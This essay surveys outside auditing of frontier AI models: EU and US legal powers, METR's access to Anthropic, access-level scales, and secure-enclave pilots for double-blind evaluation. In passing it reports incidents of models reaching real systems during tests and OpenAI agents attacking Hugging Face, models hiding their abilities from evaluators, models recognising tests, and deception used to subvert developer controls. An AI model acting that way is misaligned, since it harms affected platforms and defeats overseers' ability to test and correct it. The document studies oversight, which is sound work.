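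Meta has a point about external evaluation. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use external evaluators, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing". The objection about secrets is weaker, because the Code requires evaluators to agree to protect confidential information and allows developers to add security measures when they give deeper access.

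### What the Digital Services Act allows

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives regulators broader rights than these. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets regulators require these companies to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, including those that determine what people see.

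Article 69 goes further by letting the Commission's inspectors enter a company's premises, copy its records, and require access to its algorithms and explanations of how they work. Inspectors can also question people on site, which is useful because documents are often hard to understand without explanations from the engineers who wrote them. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models include no equivalent power of inspection.

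The DSA also lets outside researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure and agree to publish their results free of charge. The platform may ask the regulator to change the request if access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator decides whether to accept the change.

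The DSA gives researchers data about a platform and its effects, but not white-box access to the algorithm. A similar system for frontier models could let researchers apply for chains of thought or internal test results, with a regulator deciding which requests were justified. Enforcement of the DSA suggests that companies may need some pressure to comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

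### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising those assessments and the extent to which third parties took part.

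A developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of what it removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while in the EU a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

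Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and deception only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Mythos 5 incident would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

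New York's RAISE Act, after amendments agreed with the governor, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, open its model to officials or explain a particular output. A developer must describe how it uses third parties but could comply while giving them very little access. Illinois may go further. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that an Illinois law explicitly covers the development of models, and it cites annual third-party audits as one of the indirect ways US states now supervise training.

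### Federal investigators and hired auditors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can obtain more than these state laws require companies to publish. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from executives.

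The FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it may not need to know how a model works. It can compare what a company told the public with what its employees knew. It can also ask people to explain their decisions, such as why they released one version of a model and rejected another. A witness can answer such questions much more reliably than questions about what the model "believed". But the agency has to find a possible breach of consumer law, and such an investigation doesn't provide regular testing of new models.

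The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to regular oversight, though it isn't binding. On 3 December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There are no penalties for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

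None of the deadlines concerns what the auditors may see, so a company would meet its deadline whether its auditor started work on 31 December with employee-level access or with little more than a customer account. The companies also still have to fully define which "critical areas" their new internal controls will monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Semafor.

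### Do the EU's powers reach models that are still being tested?

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, it asked how they prevent theft of their models, how they monitor them after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The last question suggests that the Commission wants to know whether developers are keeping the Code's promises on access.

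In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about that summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so both cases were still at the information-request stage.

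The companies may have a defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the Act doesn't cover a model, the Commission can't use Article 92 to demand access to it.

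The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this probably doesn't help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The Claude exercises were meant to be simulations, even though the models reached real systems.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's broader argument that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life, beginning with its main training run. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and a recital calls for developers to evaluate models before first putting them on the market. Those duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

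But another recital says that the obligations for these models should apply once they are on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

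The answer may depend on whether and when the company sold each model. A company that was already selling a model when it ran the test would struggle to invoke the exclusion for activity "prior to" release. If it tested an early version and later sold the finished model, the Commission's view that both belong to one life cycle seems the better reading, at least once the model is on sale, because otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for its most dangerous tests by running them a week before launch.

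A model that never leaves the company is the hardest case, and an important one. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal research model played the largest confirmed role in the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the Act may still cover such models. One argument for this is that the recitals exempt purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify for this exemption, but one that researchers use only for experiments might.

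Even if the Commission can't get access to an internal model, it can ask how the company manages the risks of the models it sells. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a failure would allow a fine, but it wouldn't necessarily let an auditor examine the model that caused the damage.

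California's law applies to developers that have trained a frontier model, whether or not they have released it. It requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement does not give the state access to the models themselves.

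## What have outside auditors received so far?

Most outside auditors of frontier models have had black-box access for a few days or weeks, plus whatever the developer chose to tell them. METR got much more from Anthropic in 2026, including data on unreleased models, but it couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so the public record of what auditors have received is incomplete.

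### A scale for comparing audits

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in terms of what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
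|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, with the chain of thought visible and safety filters switched off if she wishes, including to versions without safety training | The system prompt, a broad description of the training data, statements about internal test results, and how the filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on her own examples, output probabilities, and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, and the settings it uses for customers | At least 20 business days |
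| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients | Detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice promises auditors "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today.

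Even AL1 includes more than auditors received in some of the audits that Charnock and colleagues cite. "Best practice" is supposed to mean what developers generally accept, but AL1 includes 20 business days because the Code describes that as appropriate for most evaluations, and auditors had often received much less. Charnock and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that no outside auditor had yet tried white-box methods on a secret model. They relied on public information, so some companies may have given auditors more access than was disclosed.

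The scale is for tests of dangerous abilities, and it suits some questions about behaviour better than others. AL2 lets an auditor train the model on a few examples, which is how Taylor and colleagues' auditors exposed a model that was hiding its abilities. But no level explicitly includes control over the prompt format and the start of the model's reply, which helped most in AuditBench. Even AL3 doesn't explicitly include records of why a developer chose one training method over another, which mattered in the Mythos 5 case.

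### Short tests in 2025

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week, about a quarter of the AL1 minimum, to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues explain that auditors with so little time usually have to rely on existing tests. They can't design new ones or repeat those that fail, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Apollo could not reasonably have expected to settle whether it had in a week. Apollo made more progress with OpenAI's o3 because it could edit that model's chain of thought.

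Government institutes have received more when testing a developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to several versions of the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also shared the filters' scores, design details and a list of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues treat this as an example of AL2. This access helps an auditor judge whether someone could get dangerous assistance from a model, but not explain why the model behaves as it does.

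Sometimes an auditor receives only an assurance from the developer. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but readers have to trust the developer that it is true.

### Checking a company's written argument

METR has also reviewed risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The auditor's work here is mainly to read documents and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

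In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but it did not accept Anthropic's argument. That argument relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

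Anthropic planned to revise the report after this review. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended reading the original, so readers can see what Anthropic first submitted. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the public report.

Access to the private version of a report can also show auditors that a public statement is less informative than it looks. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

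METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for accelerating research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The public statement wasn't necessarily false, but outsiders could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

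### METR's access to Anthropic in 2026

The table compares three of METR's engagements with Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Acceleration of AI research | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 1 September | Published 5 November | Announced 15 October |
| Access to models | Queries with the model's reasoning visible | No use of unreleased models | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff |
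| Information | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Training data and metrics, forecasts and about 15 interviews | What staff would share with colleagues working on these risks |
| Time | 10 business days | 11 weeks | Ongoing |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could review and edit it | Could redact any non-public information | Can require redactions in set categories, but can't block publication |

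For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had half the time that AL1 calls for, but it received far more than statements about Anthropic's internal results. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This gave METR less control than it would have over its own report, but it disclosed the arrangement at the top of the page.

The November assessment is even harder to place on the scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. On many points this is at least as much information as AL3 requires, and some of it goes beyond anything in the scale. But METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so on model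 access alone the assessment falls below AL1. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on this work from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a lot for an outside audit but very little compared with the staff of the company studied.

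Auditors have also had deep access inside OpenAI, but for less time. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had three weeks of access to review the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and METR published the review in October. METR has also published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned in the attack on Hugging Face. That investigation is closer to the kind of explanation a court or a victim would want.

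### What METR concluded, and what Anthropic redacted

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power used for training did not explain it.

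Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores, but not in METR's choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

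METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

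Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up, a reason METR reported without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could increase the risks that METR was assessing. But secrecy also benefits the company commercially, and an outsider can't tell whether every redaction was necessary.

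Anthropic's terms for the embedded team are much better. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the company as saying that it can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was removed. How much difference these terms make will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "information about model architectures".

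### What a reader can still check

Readers of the November assessment can examine the benchmark analysis, which suggests anything from almost no speedup at Anthropic to a near tripling of its pace, depending on the method. METR's preference for an estimate of about a twofold speedup therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR's table shows roughly what is missing, but not enough for readers to judge whether it would persuade them.

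She can also look at METR's record, which includes publishing findings that were awkward for Anthropic, such as the miscounted survey answer and the threshold the company may have crossed. That is a reason to trust METR's summary of the secret evidence, but even a careful and honest auditor can misread evidence. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more general reason to make the evidence public. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to simply verify companies' claims, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. People can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the ledgers partly because accountants share rules for reading them.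 Auditors of frontier models don't yet have such rules, and developing them will be difficult if only a few people can see the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to obtain METR's full assessment. Either approach would let someone with legal authority check METR's reasoning without disclosing it in detail to Anthropic's competitors, though a regulator would need staff who could understand the details.

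Secrecy should be less of a problem when an audit is about how a released model behaves. Suppose an auditor uses activations to discover that a model treats applicants from one district differently. She can publish the test applications and the refusal rates, and anyone with ordinary access to the same version can repeat the test without seeing the activations. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said about Anthropic's embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

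### Who the auditor depends on

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It does accept free use of models, which Anthropic provided for the November assessment and METR used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and free use, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore doesn't need fees from these companies, but much of its work would be harder if they stopped providing access and free use.

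The developer also chooses the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but an auditor that can work only with the company's permission still depends on it.

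In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. METR also shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

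Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. This problem arose on a smaller scale during the assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

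METR is still a real check on what a company says, because it can find things out and report many of them. Without METR, the public wouldn't know that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. But METR can't compel a company to answer or to change what it does, which the European Commission can do under the AI Act.

Developers have reasonable concerns, mainly about security. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and that an auditor who trains it further learns how to get around its safeguards. Auditors who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Attackers have already targeted METR. In one case, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had accidentally left exposed, and METR spent more on security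 as a result (METR, 2026).

Audits also take staff time, because someone at the company has to set up accounts, prepare documents, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with auditors and agreeing on standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each audit from scratch. A longer test can also delay a release, or leave the auditor with an outdated version if the developer keeps changing the model. For security, Charnock and colleagues recommend letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or having them work on site with accounts that expire. These measures protect the developer's secrets but leave the developer in control of the machines the auditor uses.

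## Can auditors test a model inside a secure enclave without holding it?

Auditors can test a model inside a secure enclave without holding it, at least when the tests are simple and the model is small. In 2026 two outside organisations tested one of Google's models without seeing its weights, while keeping their test questions secret from Google. They used a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Auditors could also use enclaves to help explain a model's behaviour, for example by reading its activations or training it further, but the published pilots have only run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

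Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. Sending them through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, and they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models examined. Letting the auditor work on the developer's own servers protects the model's weights but not the auditor's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect evaluators' privacy in particular.

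### How an enclave works

The protection starts with secrets built into the chip. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who runs the data centre and inspects that memory finds only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

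3. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer before it computes a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the software changes. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

4. The chip signs a report of the measurements, which is the attestation. The report includes a random number that the person requesting it has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started.

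5. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurements with the ones they expect.

6. If everything matches, they encrypt their secrets so that only this enclave can read them. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor sends her questions and scoring code.

7. When both have approved the computation, the enclave runs it, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

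A measurement alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To identify the software, the auditor needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same hash. She can compile the code and compare the hash with the measurement herself, or rely on someone she trusts to do it. If the operator has substituted different software, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

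The measurements also have to cover everything that could affect the result. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust unmeasured data. If a test program read its settings from an unmeasured file, for example, whoever controlled the file could change what the program did without changing the attestation.

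Both sides have to approve the code the enclave will run, but the developer's code may reveal how the model works, and the auditor's may reveal what she is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but she knows it can't leak her questions.

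### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It could mishandle the keys it uses to certify its chips, and it keeps the source code for the lowest software layers secret, so nobody else can rebuild them. Both sides also have to trust that the rest of the software has no serious flaws.

A cloud company willing to tamper with its own machines may not need the manufacturer's help to break an enclave's protection, although Trask and colleagues argue that it would. Researchers have defeated several manufacturers' enclaves using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. In the worst cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws with updates, but they usually reply that they don't design enclaves to withstand an attacker with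 physical access to the machine.

An attacker may be able to infer secrets without opening the machine, by using side channels such as how long a computation takes. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Audits* that attestation helps because it identifies the software an enclave is running, so people can refuse to use a version with a known flaw. Attestation doesn't help against a flaw nobody has reported.

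Physical attacks are a bigger concern in audits than in most uses of enclaves. A company that rents an enclave to process payroll data is mainly guarding against a cloud provider with little interest in the data. In an audit, the frontier developer may own the data centre and have an obvious interest in seeing the auditor's questions. If the auditor provided the machine instead, the developer would worry about the auditor seeing the model's weights. A data centre owned by a third party would reduce both risks.

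Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak them.

### The pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a secure enclave trial with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The researcher who wrote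 the test could also see the model's architecture, which a developer with a secret model would probably not accept.

Schnabl and colleagues measured cost and accuracy the following year. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models. They compressed each weight to four bits to fit the model into memory. The table shows results for 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, along with speed and price.

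| | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave seems to have made little difference to accuracy, since the compressed model did about as well outside it. Compression probably caused most of the loss. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put this at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost difference between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

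Enclaves that include a GPU should add far less computing overhead than those without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold, while Nvidia has reported a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for its H100 chip. Even the higher estimate is well below the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs, which still multiply the computing needed many times over.

The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material at risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it in August. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025 whose weights are secret. The auditing institute AVERI tested it on reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons,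 cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the evaluators' questions nor the model's answers. AVERI decrypted the answers to its own questions, and its staff judged them. The technical paper gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure worked but not how safe the model is.

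Trask and colleagues are open about several weaknesses in the pilot:

- Gemini's software relied on some of Google's own secret operations, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. It knew this and went ahead.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished version exactly, because building it requires Google's private signing keys.
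- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore supplied the model, some of the code that AVERI could not inspect, the data centre and the service that verified the enclave. AVERI's questions were well protected against leaking accidentally into Google's training data, but much less protected against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. Nothing suggests that Google made such an attempt. Accidental leaks are a real problem, so the pilot was a clear improvement on sending the questions through an ordinary interface.

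The pilot also used only one GPU, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the H100's protection covers a single GPU, and that linking several would probably require extra hardware to encrypt the data passing between them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of H100s and newer chips as their next step. Until someone shows that an enclave can span such a cluster, the pilots are weak evidence that an enclave can hold one of the largest models.

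Even so, Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than the cost of computing. The 28-minute trial had already suggested this.

### Could an auditor explain a model from inside an enclave?

A benchmark is an easy case because the auditor can write all her questions in advance and needs only the answers or a score. An auditor trying to explain a behaviour usually doesn't know at the start which analyses she will need. She might notice an odd answer, look at the activations behind it, suppress one of them and run the model again. If both sides had to approve each step at the pace of the 2024 trial, 50 steps would take more than 22 hours of meetings.

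The two sides could instead agree on a set of operations at the start and let the auditor combine them as she likes. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed such a design. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services and worked with Pour Demain, says that auditors could record activations and steer the model by changing them, while the system restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. Someone still has to negotiate the list of operations and decide what happens when the enclave gets something wrong. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* treats both as problems of process that better hardware won't solve.

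Activations are harder to release safely than test scores. Suppose a model computes 8,000 values at each layer for every token, and an auditor wants to copy the values from one layer out of the enclave for 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At two bytes per value, that is 1.6 gigabytes of data, which a competitor might use to work out part of the model's design.

An auditor often doesn't need to take the model's activations out of the enclave. In the test for political bias that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor trains a classifier to infer a user's politics from the activations. The enclave could train the classifier and release only its accuracy. The same approach would work for many tests of an explanation, because the auditor usually needs to know how much a behaviour changed and doesn't need the full set of activations.

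Limiting how much data leaves the enclave also makes a large model very hard to steal. At ten megabytes a day, copying a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 270 years. The limit gives much less protection to small secrets, such as the number of layers, because they fit in a few characters. A dishonest auditor could also hide information in results that look innocent, for example in the last digits of a long list of scores. The developer can reduce this risk by rounding the scores.

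*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out individual details from them. Noise and rounding protect the developer but make the auditor's results less precise. If an auditor is testing whether a change of address raises a refusal rate from 70 to 75 per cent, too much noise could hide the difference.

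Further training may suit an enclave better than exporting activations does. The auditor could send a few correct examples of a task, and the enclave could train a temporary copy of the model on them, test it, release the score and destroy the copy. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, this kind of access exposed the models that were hiding their abilities. Training needs considerably more memory than running the model, so the one-GPU limit would become a problem sooner.

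An enclave would also allow a fairer test of a developer's explanation. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, tested their explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers on 129 questions of their own. With an enclave, an auditor could supply new questions of the same kind, and the company could supply the model and its features. Both would learn whether the explanation held on the new questions, without seeing each other's material.

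Enclaves could also make it safer for a developer to switch off its own logs when the European Commission requires this during an evaluation. The 2024 trial gave both sides a shared record of the actions taken in the project. A similar record could list the approved operations an evaluator ran and the amount of data that left the enclave, without including her questions.

### Research interfaces, site visits and tiers of access

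An auditor can also study a model's internals without an enclave, through a research interface on the developer's servers. She might request the activations at a certain layer, or have the server suppress a feature and continue running the model. The server carries out only the kinds of request the developer has approved. Researchers call this structured access, and Tlaie and Farrell cite the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight as examples of existing tools.

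A research interface needs no special hardware, so it can work with the largest models. But the developer can see every request, and the auditor has to trust that the replies came from the right model. Putting the interface inside an enclave would address both problems, which is roughly what Pour Demain proposes.

An auditor working under supervision on the developer's premises can read training records and ask the engineers why they made a decision, whereas an enclave contains only what somebody has chosen to load into it. On the premises she might learn, for example, that Anthropic decided to drop some of Mythos 5's training tasks.

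Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the most secure option, because the developer keeps full control of access to its model, but called it "currently unfeasible". They expected governments to resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage, and noted that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are good reasons not to rely on compulsory cross-border inspections, but weaker objections to voluntary arrangements, which they also recommended. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has since shown that a company can give outsiders much the same access as its own staff.

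Working on site has its own security problems. The developer usually controls the computers and could watch the auditor's tests. The auditor leaves with whatever she remembers, which no limit on exported data can prevent.

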